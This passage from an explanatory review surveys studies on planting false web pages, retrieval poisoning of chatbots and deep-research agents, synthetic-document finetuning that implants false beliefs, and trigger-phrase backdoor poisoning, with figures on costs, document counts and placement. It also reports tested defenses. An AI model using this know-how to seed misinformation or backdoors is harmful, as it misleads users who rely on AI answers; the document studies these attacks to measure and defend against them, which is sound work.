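Even this overstates the gain, because one answer can cite several articles. If the team asked each question once per platform, each gadget had 50 answers. The 24 citations of the single article then came from 24 different answers, or 48%. For the gadget with 20 articles, ChatGPT, Qwen and the Google product cited nothing, so at most 35 of the 50 answers (70%) can have included a citation. The share of answers citing any planted article would then have risen by less than half, while the number of planted links in a typical answer rose considerably.

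Besides having different numbers of articles, the gadgets were separate inventions that the team published at different times. In the ten-topic follow-up, citation rates varied more than twofold between inventions with the same number of articles. The researchers therefore call the increase an association. Six results would fall into ascending order by chance only once in 720 tries, so the trend is probably real, but its steepness is very uncertain. The pattern was less consistent on individual platforms. Grok cited more articles at every step, while Wenxin and Doubao peaked at 15 articles, and the Google product cited only the gadgets with the fewest articles.

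None of the six gadgets had existing web coverage either, so the test shows only what extra articles add when they have nothing to displace. Their effect may be quite different on a topic that is already covered.

#### Forty posts against one

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that where a post appears can matter more than how many posts there are. The team wrote pairs of articles about five obscure travel destinations. The articles in each pair had the same structure and length but gave conflicting details, such as low prices in one and high prices in the other. The team put one article on a website that the AI platforms cite often and the other on a site that they rarely or never cite.

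In all five pairs, the article on the frequently cited site appeared in an answer first. The team then kept adding articles to the other site until a platform cited one or repeated a marker. This took at least 20 articles, and 40 articles on a self-hosted blog produced neither result within a week. The standard for success was low, since a single citation by any of the ten platforms was enough.

This was also the only experiment in the study in which planted claims contradicted each other, and the more numerous claims did not prevail. The tone of the articles may have contributed along with their placement, since in the paper's summaries the frequently cited site has the more favorable account of the destination in every pair. The researchers warn against turning the numbers into an exchange rate between sites.

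The result agrees with the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, in which one page per void appeared in 31% of answers overall, but low-visibility pages never appeared. Ordinary search shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. The marketing-software company SE Ranking published 2,000 AI-written articles on 20 new websites. PPC Land reports that the articles ranked in Google at first but had disappeared from its results after three months. An AI platform that searches through Google's results would stop finding such pages too.

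#### What $14 bought

Liu and colleagues bought 13 posts from a marketing vendor for $14, or about $1.08 each. At that rate, a thousand would cost around $1,100. The vendor used accounts with a history of posting about unrelated businesses, and put most of the posts on websites that AI platforms often cite.

Doubao cited one of the posts, which shows that someone can buy a place in an AI answer about a subject with no coverage, in this case an imaging technique the researchers had invented. The researchers treat this as a single confirmed case and don't estimate a success rate. The citation is also weak evidence of what it would cost to displace existing coverage. If the 14th post and the 1,000th are as easy to ignore as the 40 posts on the blog, a low price per post won't help a buyer displace that coverage.

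### Would planted pages have to outnumber the reliable ones?

A chatbot writes from a limited number of retrieved pages, so planted pages would have to compete for perhaps ten places rather than match thousands of reliable pages one for one. In the void with 20 articles, planted links took an average of at least about 3.7 places in each answer that cited any. That average comes from 128 citations in at most 35 answers, again assuming that the team asked each question once.

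Those places are much harder to get when a fact is established. If thousands of reliable pages cover it, many are probably on websites the platform already favors, and planted content would have to displace them. Adding posts elsewhere may have no effect, as happened with the 40 posts on the blog. The number of posts needed could therefore be much smaller than the number of reliable pages if the posts appear on favored sites, but on other sites no number may be enough.

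Planted pages may not need to be a majority of the retrieved documents to affect an answer. Systems that retrieve documents before answering tend to favor the claim with more documents behind it, according to *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025), but the minority claim can still appear in the answer, which may not endorse it.

Planted text can also avoid competing with established pages by appearing on one that already ranks well. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied AI agents that run many searches and write a report from the results. For popular subjects such as restaurants and antivirus software, the agents kept retrieving the same few pages that the public can edit or comment on. The team simulated a short addition to one of these pages by altering the search results before they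 reached the agent. In runs where the agent received the altered page, 30–53% of the reports mentioned the invented product or business that the addition promoted when it made up no more than 4% of a discussion thread.

Altering more pages again made a modest difference. In tests where the agents saw only the short extracts that accompany search results, they mentioned the planted content in 38–51% of reports when one page was altered and in 42–62% when several were. Extensive coverage of the topic did not prevent this, because the content was added to existing pages and so did not have to compete with them.

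But these were recommendations, and a report can add an invented restaurant to its list without removing a real one. In the paper's example, a report on Mexican food in Austin still listed a well-known local restaurant first and recommended the invented one further down. A question about the boiling point of water has only one answer, and a false figure in a comment would usually appear on the same page as the correct one.

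## Does a false page beat what the model already knows?

A false page often overrides what the model already knows, at least when an experimenter gives the model the text directly. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) placed one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time. But that result depends heavily on the instructions. When a follow-up told five models to answer from their own knowledge, the rate at which they followed the false sentence ranged from 6% to 71% across models.

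Most experiments of this kind test whether a strong prior, or accurate pages retrieved alongside the false one, keeps the answer correct. They don't test whether the planted page would rank high enough in search results to be retrieved, which it may not if the subject is already well covered.

### How a knowledge-conflict experiment works

Researchers ask a model the same question with and without a false document and compare the answers. *Search From the Start* (2026) uses the example of Albert Einstein's birth year, which is 1879. A typical experiment on that fact would have four steps:

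1. **Test the prior.** The researchers ask for the year without supplying any documents. They keep the question only if the model answers 1879.
2. **Create the conflict.** They write a document, or alter a real one, so that it gives the year as 1889.
3. **Ask again.** The model now receives the document and the question together.
4. **Sort the answers.** An answer of 1879 means that the model kept its prior, and 1889 means that it followed the document. Some answers do neither, such as a refusal or a third year.

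If 100 questions pass the first step and the model follows the document on 60 of them, the override rate is 60%. Small changes in the test's design can change this rate a lot. Without the first step, the count includes questions the model couldn't answer anyway, so some "overrides" only fill gaps in its knowledge. If a computer scores replies by searching for "1889", it also counts replies that mention the year only to reject it as overrides.

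### Confidence and plausibility

The early studies seemed to contradict each other. Jeripity Venkata recounts that Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped names in existing passages and found that models ignored the altered passage about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages that argued for the false answer, and models followed about 96% of them. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the text, because a passage with one swapped name still contains details that fit the original. Someone who writes a planted page from scratch can leave such details out.

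*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested whether models keep their own answers when a document contradicts them. The researchers collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and changed the answer in each supporting document, with changes ranging from slight to absurd. When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, Claude Opus followed the document 31% of the time, GPT-4o 61% and GPT-3.5 63%.

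The model followed the document somewhat less often when it was more confident in its original answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that the model assigned to the words of that answer. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the model followed the document 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject. Even at the steepest rate, a completely confident model would follow the document only 45 points less often than one with no confidence.

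The size of the error also mattered. In one example, the reference document gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, as 30 mg for treating agitation. Without the document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It switched to 30 when the document gave 30 and to 45 when an altered version gave 45, but stayed at 20 when the altered dose was 3, 12 or 300. Because GPT-4o had the wrong dose to begin with, this example shows the effect of plausibility, not the loss of a known fact. Some of the questions were also faulty, including one in which the Olympic speed-skating record for 10,000 meters is 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of over 700 kilometers an hour.

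If the pattern holds for established facts, a false page should more easily shift a chatbot's answer for a mountain's height by a few meters than its answer for the boiling point of water by fifty degrees.

Another early experiment used argument instead of documents. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Earth is Flat because*, took facts that a model had answered correctly and tried to persuade it otherwise over up to four turns of conversation. GPT-4 changed its answer on 20.7% of the facts, ChatGPT on 50.1% and the small open model Llama-2-7B on 78.2%. Models that answered more questions correctly at the start tended to be harder to persuade. However, the false claims came from the user, so some of these changes may reflect a tendency to agree with users that would not apply to a web page.

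### Famous facts and specialist facts

Most of Jeripity Venkata's 450 questions were about creative works, such as who directed a film. The experiment divided the questions into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page each month, a stand-in for how often the fact appeared in a model's training data.

With the false sentence alone, popularity hardly mattered for four of the five models, which followed the sentence on 94–99% of the questions in the most popular group. Llama 4 Maverick followed it on 95% of the obscure questions but 72% of the popular ones.

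Fame mattered much more when the model answered the question before seeing the false sentence. All five models then followed the sentence less often on popular questions than on obscure ones. Llama's rate, for example, was 84.6% on obscure questions and 53.8% on popular ones. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of page views (nearly a tripling, if the logarithm is natural) cut the odds of following the sentence by 31–40%. Across all questions, answering first lowered Claude's rate from 99.1% to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's from 98.4% to 84.0%. A chatbot that searches usually reads the pages before it answers, which is closer to the first version of the test, where fame made little difference.

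The near-perfect rates probably overstate the danger to established facts. The experiment asked every model every question, whether or not it could answer unaided. The "popular" group started at about 2,900 page views a month, so it included many subjects most people have never heard of. A bare statement placed before a question can also look like a premise the user wants the model to accept.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, addressed the first of these problems by using 86 advanced exam questions in psychology, economics and health that all five models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, answered correctly at least 80% of the time without help. For each question, a language model chose the most plausible wrong option and wrote a document supporting it. The tested models followed the document in a majority of cases, although the GPT and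 Claude models did so less often than the others.

Luo and colleagues also ran the same models on FaithEval, an older benchmark whose false documents contradict common sense or widely accepted facts, and the models mostly still gave the correct answer. This is probably the most relevant result for the boiling point of water, because any false answer to that question looks obviously wrong. But many established facts are specialist knowledge, and a wrong answer about the results of a psychology experiment can look as reasonable as the right one. Even if a model answers both questions equally well on its own, a false document may be much more likely to change its answer about the experiment.

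Training may also make a strong prior less protective. *Search From the Start* describes a language model that learned to search during its initial training instead of afterwards. Both correct evidence and false evidence, such as a text giving Einstein's birth year as 1889, shifted its preferences more than they shifted those of ordinary models. A model that relies more on retrieved text can correct outdated knowledge more easily, but planted pages also influence it more.

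### Do accurate pages protect the answer?

A search about an established fact usually returns accurate pages along with any false one. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) tested such mixtures on questions about common misconceptions. Each model received three passages, of which none, one, two or all were false. The table shows how often a model got a question wrong that it had answered correctly without passages.

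| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Even in the first row, where the models saw no false passages, they abandoned about two-fifths of their correct answers. Yigit-Sert had a program pick the accurate passages from Wikipedia, and some may have been incomplete or irrelevant. The effect of the false text is therefore the increase over the first row. One false passage among three added 4 percentage points for GPT-4o and 6 for Llama, or about three questions each. Three false passages added 19 points for GPT-4o and 15 for Llama.

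GPT-4o made only slightly more errors when false passages outnumbered accurate ones than when they were in the minority, and Llama made no more errors with three false passages than with two. These results don't suggest that the models simply give whichever answer appears in most of the passages. The sample was small, with 74 usable questions for GPT-4o and 49 for Llama, and the error count includes all wrong answers, not only those that repeated the false passage.

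*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) reports that systems using Llama 3.3 70B became less accurate as researchers added one to three false documents to the accurate ones. *MIRAGE* (2025) instead kept one false document about a biomedical question and raised the number of accurate documents from one to five. The false document succeeded less often with each addition, but it still sometimes succeeded against all five. Part of that decline may have occurred because the system passed only five documents to the model, so when there were six, the false one could be left out.

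*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found stronger protection. On science questions, once the model had enough accurate sentences, adding an equal number of contradictory ones did not lower its accuracy. The paper attributes this to models favoring text that agrees with what they learned in training. If that is right, accurate pages and a correct prior reinforce each other, and false pages would have to outnumber accurate ones to change the answer. This advantage would exist for an established fact but not in a data void.

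Additional pages may make a model less likely to follow a false one, even if nobody chose them to correct the error. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the false one, GPT-4o followed the false document 38% of the time, down from 58%. Claude Opus's rate fell from 29% to 24%.

#### Accurate pages without a prior

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested how accurate pages fare against a false one when the model doesn't already know the answer. They generated four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, then removed any question that GPT-5 could answer from memory in at least two of four attempts. An AI agent could search the articles and read any number of them. In half of the runs, the researchers put one false article, written for the question, at the top of the first search results.

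With the false article present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and that of OpenAI's o3 model fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. The agents hardly investigated further when the article was there. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 searches and page views with it and 6.45 without it. Human volunteers using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, but only a small number took part.

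Most of the volunteers rejected the false article, so the accurate articles contained enough information to do so. GPT-5 usually didn't reject it, and had no learned answer to make it look suspicious. The experiment can't show how much a learned answer would have helped, because it had no matching questions about real facts. It also tested older models, and only with the false article placed first.

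#### Copies can count as extra evidence

Language models often don't distinguish between planted pages that repeat a claim from one source and pages that support it independently. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting information about fictional people, places and products. The models generally favored government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. Repeating the social media claim once reversed the preference for the government source.

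The copy had a similar effect whether it came from a second user or the same one, shifting the models' answers by about 34 points with two users and 30 points with one. But when Schuster and colleagues credited a single copy of the claim to both users, the models still favored the government source. They were responding mainly to the repeated text, and much less to the number of people behind it. Additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% in one small model.

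Dividing a text into more pieces has a similar effect. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small open models the same 160 words as either one search record or four. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points.

Neither experiment used established facts. The models had no prior information about the fictional people, and the record-splitting test used debatable claims and questions with conflicting evidence online. Repetition might have much less influence on an answer the model is already very likely to give. Jeripity Venkata cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2022) in which models given 50 to 100 passages answered from memory less than 3.6% of the time, so enough agreeing pages can apparently override what a model learned in training. For an established fact,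 however, most pages in a set that large would be accurate.

### One document in a research agent's report

Deep-research agents run many searches before writing a report, so a false claim can enter at several points. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks to two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three language models. They wrote one false conclusion for each task and counted the attempt as a success only if the final report endorsed that conclusion.

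No report reached the false conclusion when the agents had no false documents. With one false document available, 54.7% did, averaged over the six combinations of agent and model. Adding more raised the rate only slightly, to 59.5% with two, 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. Additional documents had a larger effect on Google's Gemini Deep Research, which the team tested separately. Its rate rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three, then stayed between 50% and 56% with more.

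The team also varied who had supposedly published the documents, how they were written, when they entered the research and where they appeared in the search results.

| Condition | Six open-source combinations | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High-authority institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium-authority institution | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low-authority institution | 46.2% | 8% |
| Written as a research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
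| Written as a blog post | 53.0% | 41% |
| Written as a news article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Written as a social media post | 37.5% | 28% |
| Introduced in the first search | 40.5% | not tested |
| Introduced during later searches | 44.2% | not tested |
| Introduced just before writing | 85.5% | not tested |
| Front of the search results | 66.2% | not tested |
| Spread through the results | 65.5% | not tested |
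| Back of the results | 64.5% | not tested |

Timing had the largest effect on the open-source agents. If a document arrived early, later searches could turn up contrary evidence or push it out of the agent's notes, but no searches followed a document that arrived just before the agent started writing. Gemini's 8% for low-authority institutions shows that a document's apparent source can matter a great deal in some products, though the open-source agents responded to it less.

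Rank made almost no difference, which seems at odds with the collapse Shah and Ozgur observed after putting a false article first. But they never tried a lower position, where the article might have worked nearly as well. The rank result also applies only to documents already in the search results.

#### The documents started inside the search pool

Zhu and colleagues placed the documents in the collection that the open-source agents searched and gave them to Gemini as local files, rather than publishing them on the web. A real planted page would first have to be retrieved from the open web, and the experiment skipped that step.

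The agents still had to retrieve the documents from the collection. With up to three documents available, they retrieved at least one in 72–98% of tasks, and when they did, they endorsed the false conclusion 51–81% of the time. For example, WebThinker running on the Intern-S1-Pro model retrieved at least one document in 72.0% of tasks and endorsed the false conclusion in 76.4% of those, or about 55% of all tasks.

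Averaged over the six combinations, the agents retrieved a document in about 92% of tasks and endorsed its conclusion in about 67% of those. If they had retrieved one in only 30% of tasks but endorsed it at the same rate, about 20% of reports would have contained false conclusions (0.30 × 0.67). The 54.7% figure therefore doesn't estimate what one page on the open web would achieve.

#### Were the false conclusions about known facts?

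The result also combines false conclusions that reliable evidence contradicts with false conclusions about things that demonstrably did not exist. Zhu and colleagues checked all 100 against authoritative sources to confirm they were false, but they don't report separate rates for the two kinds.

The paper's main worked example is an invented feature of a real chemistry program, with made-up accuracy gains and adoption figures. A model may have learned a lot about the program without learning that it lacks this feature. Accepting the feature is therefore closer to filling a data void, as with an invented eye disease, than to changing an established fact such as Einstein's birth year.

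The rate of zero without false documents doesn't show whether the agents already knew about the subject. An agent that knew nothing about it would also score zero, because it is very unlikely to invent the same feature and statistics by chance. The 54.7% could come mostly from filling gaps, mostly from overturning knowledge, or equally from both. The team has released its dataset, so other researchers could sort the 100 conclusions into these two kinds and test each separately.

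#### Two defenses

Zhu and colleagues tested two defenses for DeerFlow. One added a general instruction to treat retrieved claims as unverified until reliable sources supported them. The other sent the finished report to a second agent, which searched for evidence on each important claim and corrected or removed those that failed this check.

Without a defense, the three models endorsed the false conclusion in 60–76% of reports. The instruction lowered the range to 37–57%, and the second, fact-checking agent lowered it to 20–58%. Using both brought the lowest rate to 15%, but Intern-S1-Pro endorsed the false conclusion slightly more often with both (62%) than with either alone (57% and 58%). The fact-checking agent searched the same collection as the first agent, so it could find the false documents again and treat them as confirmation. The same could happen on the web if a planted page ranks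 well for both the original question and the fact-check.

### Why the results disagree

Experiments have found very different rates at which false statements override what models already know. In conversations that Xu and colleagues ran in 2023, a single unsupported false statement changed only 4.1% of the most resistant model's correct answers. In Jeripity Venkata's 2026 test, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed a single unsupported false sentence in 98–99% of their answers. The tasks were too different for these results to show that models have become much easier to mislead.

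Xu and colleagues used only facts that the model had just answered correctly, and presented the false claim as the user's belief. Jeripity Venkata included questions that the model might not have been able to answer, and gave the false sentence as background information. Even within that experiment, having the model answer first or telling it to use its own knowledge lowered the rate. A model given a document and a question may assume that the answer should come from the document. That is appropriate when a user wants a contract summarized, but it could lead the model to repeat a false claim from a planted page.

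In the study by Zhu and colleagues, whether models rejected false documents depended heavily on the task. The team kept a document only if five search-enabled models, asked to check it, all classified it as misleading. Those five included the three models that later ran the agents. Although these models had identified the documents as false when checking was their whole task, as agents they endorsed the conclusions in more than half of their reports.

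Models also differ widely in how often they follow false pages, but more capable models aren't consistently better at resisting them. In *ClashEval*, Claude Opus followed false documents about half as often as GPT-4o, though GPT-4o ranked higher in general use at the time. Of the three models Zhu and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored highest on a general intelligence index but produced the most false conclusions with WebThinker. With DeerFlow, the weakest model produced the most.

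Security tests of single false documents show the same variation across models. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five kinds of single-document attack on eight models and three sets of questions. The paper's own attack had the highest success rate on the small model Mistral-7B for all three sets, but other attacks did better on some of the other models. Five defenses lowered the success rates, but each left some attacks working. A high success rate on one model therefore doesn't reliably predict how a current chatbot would respond.

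The studies also count different outcomes. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the reply contained the false answer, so their success rates could include replies that mentioned the answer but rejected it. Yigit-Sert counted any wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues counted only endorsements of one particular conclusion, so an agent could accept several false details from a document without being counted.

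Counting only final answers can also miss warnings elsewhere in the replies. In the multiple-choice test by Luo and colleagues, about a third of the replies pointed out that the document conflicted with what the model had learned, and those replies were much more likely to give the correct answer. Gemini and the two open-weight models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning, which chatbots often hide, than in the explanation meant for the user. In a second test, the researchers asked the models to do practical tasks based on the false documents, such as drafting an official leaflet. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the others, while GPT-5.4 usually did the task but corrected the false claim more often than any other model. Either response would protect a reader, but only the correction would supply the correct fact.

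## How many false training documents overwrite a learned fact?

In the closest controlled test, getting a model to accept a false claim usually took 2,000 to 10,000 documents about that claim, and claims that contradicted basic science took more. In another experiment, 128 short sentences per country were enough to make some models favor a wrong capital when tested directly. But both experiments trained finished models further on concentrated false text, whereas planted pages would normally be scattered among trillions of words of other writing.

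### Four kinds of false claim

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can come to treat a false claim the way it treats genuine knowledge. They used synthetic document finetuning, which means giving a finished model extra training on invented documents. These were news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other texts set in a world where the claim is true. A language model wrote 40,000 of them for each claim. The researchers mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web texts and trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, on the mixture.

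They repeated this for 24 false claims in four classes, according to how much the model had already learned that contradicted them.

| Class | Example | What the model had learned |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts the claim |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
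| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts the claim on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic physics, which has an inverse square law |

The first class resembles a data void, though imperfectly, and the last resembles an established fact. Slocum and colleagues built the first class from surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the false version was often that the event had not happened. The model already tended toward that version before finetuning, whereas it would have learned nothing about an invented disease.

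### Two thousand to ten thousand documents

The researchers trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. They then asked the models questions about the claim, and another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one. The models typically began to agree with the false version between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens at about 500 tokens per document. At 10,000 documents, agreement was already high for the subtle and before-cutoff claims, but for the egregious claims it kept rising up to 40,000.

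Four doses are too few to give a precise ratio between the thresholds for plausible and egregious claims. If a plausible claim took hold at just over 2,000 documents and an egregious one at just under 40,000, the ratio would be about 20. Thresholds of 9,000 and 11,000 would fit the same results but give a ratio of about 1.2.

How strongly the model favored the true answer beforehand predicted the outcome well. Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false option. On most tests, that probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between the 24 claims. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted much less.

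With the total amount of training held constant, making many passes over a smaller set of documents worked nearly as well as using 40,000 different ones, but only for the more plausible claims. For one egregious claim, agreement fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers used 2,000 documents instead of 40,000. A company that removes duplicates before training, as Anthropic does, would remove many exact copies of a planted page.

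The apparent source of the documents had no strong effect when Slocum and colleagues rewrote them to credit well-known institutions, fictional ones or none. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, however, Gemini Deep Research responded strongly to the apparent source of documents it read while answering. The apparent source may matter when a model reads a document while answering, but have little effect when the model is trained on it.

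Generating 40,000 documents was cheap, at about $80 per claim with one commercial model and $16 with another, but getting them into a company's training data is a separate problem.

### Beliefs that collapsed under questioning

Slocum and colleagues also challenged the finetuned models. In one test, they told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the false claim. In a third, another language model argued against the claim over four turns of conversation.

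Most of the false beliefs survived all three, and those that failed were mainly the egregious claims. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. So whether a given number of false documents changes a chatbot's answer can depend on whether the user asks a plain question or asks it to check a claim.

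None of four ways of extending a model's reasoning consistently reduced its agreement with implanted false claims. The researchers tested this by implanting six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before answering, and letting it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens.

Implausible claims also produced different activity inside the model. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, then trained simple classifiers to distinguish them using the model's internal activity. The classifiers identified most of the false claims, but mistook every after-cutoff claim and three of the five before-cutoff claims for genuine knowledge. The researchers caution that a detectable difference doesn't prove the model disbelieves a claim, since the classifier may have picked up a quirk of the synthetic text.

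### A thousand wrong capitals

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight open models on short sentences that named the wrong capital for a country, such as Berlin for France. They trained matched control models on the same sentences with the right capital. The direct test was whether a model gave the wrong capital a higher probability than the right one when completing a sentence about the country.

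After 1,000 false sentences per country, the models preferred the wrong capital in 95.8–100% of direct tests. The researchers then used a guessing game to check whether the models would act on that preference. In the game, the model answers seven yes-or-no questions from a simple program, each about whether the country's capital is one of four named cities. The program then picks whichever of its eight city cards best fits the answers. Because the program always uses the same rule, its pick can change only if the model's answers change.

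| Model | False sentences per country | Preferred wrong capital on direct test | Wrong capital picked in game | Same, after training on true sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 500 | 54.5% | 17.7% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1,000 | 100% | 21.3% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128 | 100% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,000 | 99.4% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,000 | 100% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
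| Gemma-2-9B | 128 | 100% | 8.7% | 2.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,000 | 98.6% | 13.4% | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4,000 | 99.7% | 19.6% | 2.4% |

Across eight models, 1,000 false sentences raised the share of games that ended with the planted capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Part of the gap comes from the game, which is designed to tolerate one wrong answer, but it already appeared in the individual questions. When a question distinguished the two capitals, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave the answer that fit the wrong one on 42% of boards, compared with 27–29% after truthful training.

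The models also made other mistakes. Gemma's overall accuracy in the game fell by 26 points, more than twice as much as its picks of the planted capital rose. A model can lead the program to a third city if it answers some questions as if the capital were Paris and others as if it were Berlin.

These doses look tiny next to those of Slocum and colleagues. In the runs with the smallest models, 1,000 sentences of 8 to 20 tokens each came to at most 20,000 tokens, compared with at least a million for Slocum's documents. The models trained on each sentence three times, but the larger difference is probably in the tests. Tian and Rizoiu compared two possible endings to a sentence much like the ones in training, while Slocum and colleagues graded whole answers. Slocum's models also used their false beliefs in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven after learning that cakes bake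 at 450°F instead of 350°F. The sentences about capitals came from only five templates, and Slocum and colleagues found that more varied documents made a belief carry over to other tasks much better.

False sentences can greatly weaken a learned fact before they change the model's answer. After training on 500 of them, Qwen2.5-0.5B still assigned the right capital a higher probability than the wrong one in 15 of 33 cases. In those cases, the right capital had been about 100 million times as probable per token after truthful training, but was now only about 1.2 times as probable. Checking the model's answers would have revealed no problem with these facts, although a slightly larger dose might have reversed them.

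#### Putting the truth back

Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair Qwen2.5-1.5B by training it further on text that didn't mention the affected countries. The number of answers that began with the wrong city rose instead, from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on the true sentences worked much better on the direct test, where the models went back to preferring the right capital in at least 96% of comparisons. In one version of the experiment, however, their accuracy in the game fell to 10.8%, slightly worse than picking a card at random, while models that had never seen the false sentences scored 88.4% after the same correction. Most of the errors made by the models that had seen the false sentences were not the planted capital, and those models' yes-or-no answers had become close to guesses.

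In that version, the false sentences had replaced all the true ones. When the true sentences stayed in the training text next to the false ones, as they would on the web, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. The severe damage may therefore be rare in practice, and the evidence for it comes from three runs of one small model.

### The arson story that outlived its number

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's bushfires. The police said they had taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people, and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

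The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 100 passages from the posts, which made up 1.76% of the training text. When asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, the model claimed there had been arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected posts and 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text. Seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183, and others gave 13, 18 or 133.

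A second set of runs varied the number and the wording separately. Passages describing arrests for arson led to the false claim in 58% of answers when the passages gave the correct number, 24, and in 67% when they gave the wrong number, 183. Passages describing charges never led to it, even with the wrong number. Searching only for "183" would have missed more than half of the false answers in the first experiment.

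Replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 at an early checkpoint to 3 of 48 at the final one. But errors in decisions that depended on whether the number was above 50 or 100 rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. Some of this increase was ordinary drift, because errors also rose in the models trained on neutral text, from 55 to 68.

A hundred passages is few, and in a single run with 25, the model asserted arrests in 6 of 12 answers. But the model probably had little knowledge to overturn, since none of the final models gave the correct number, including those trained on the corrected posts. Newspapers around the world covered the bushfires, but for a small model, the police figures were closer to a gap in its knowledge than to an established fact.

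### Why 250 documents is not the answer

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents can alter a model's behavior regardless of how much other text it learns from. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The planted documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to make the models produce gibberish after the phrase. Planting 100 documents failed, but planting 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text.

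The figure of 250 documents is evidence about filling a data void, not an estimate of how many it takes to overwrite a learned fact. The attack relies on a trigger phrase that ordinary writing gives the model no reason to associate with anything, so no other documents compete with the planted ones. By contrast, a great many documents correctly name the capital of France, and each of them counteracts the false ones. Even for data voids, 250 is only a rough guide, because producing gibberish after a trigger is a different task from asserting a claim.

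Further training on clean text can also weaken the effect, as it gradually did in a related experiment where the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether either behavior survives the additional training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot.

#### When clean text makes the trigger stronger

Adding accurate text doesn't always weaken the effect of planted text. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, finetuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users to the training data, the finetuned model responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none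 that didn't.

The first set of lists probably didn't show whether German went with the name or with the task of listing numbers, and the ordinary lists then ruled out the task, leaving the name. Clean data unrelated to number lists gave no such contrast and produced no German.

Removing the names eliminated the effect in all nine settings Clarke and colleagues tried. The effect is therefore unlikely to apply to an established fact, because people ask about such facts in ordinary words, with no cue that separates the false documents from the true ones. They also finetuned small models and did not test pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from its whole collection of text.

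### Does the count or the share decide?

Suppose that a training set has *f* false documents and *t* true ones on the same question. The false share is then

*s* = *f* / (*f* + *t*)

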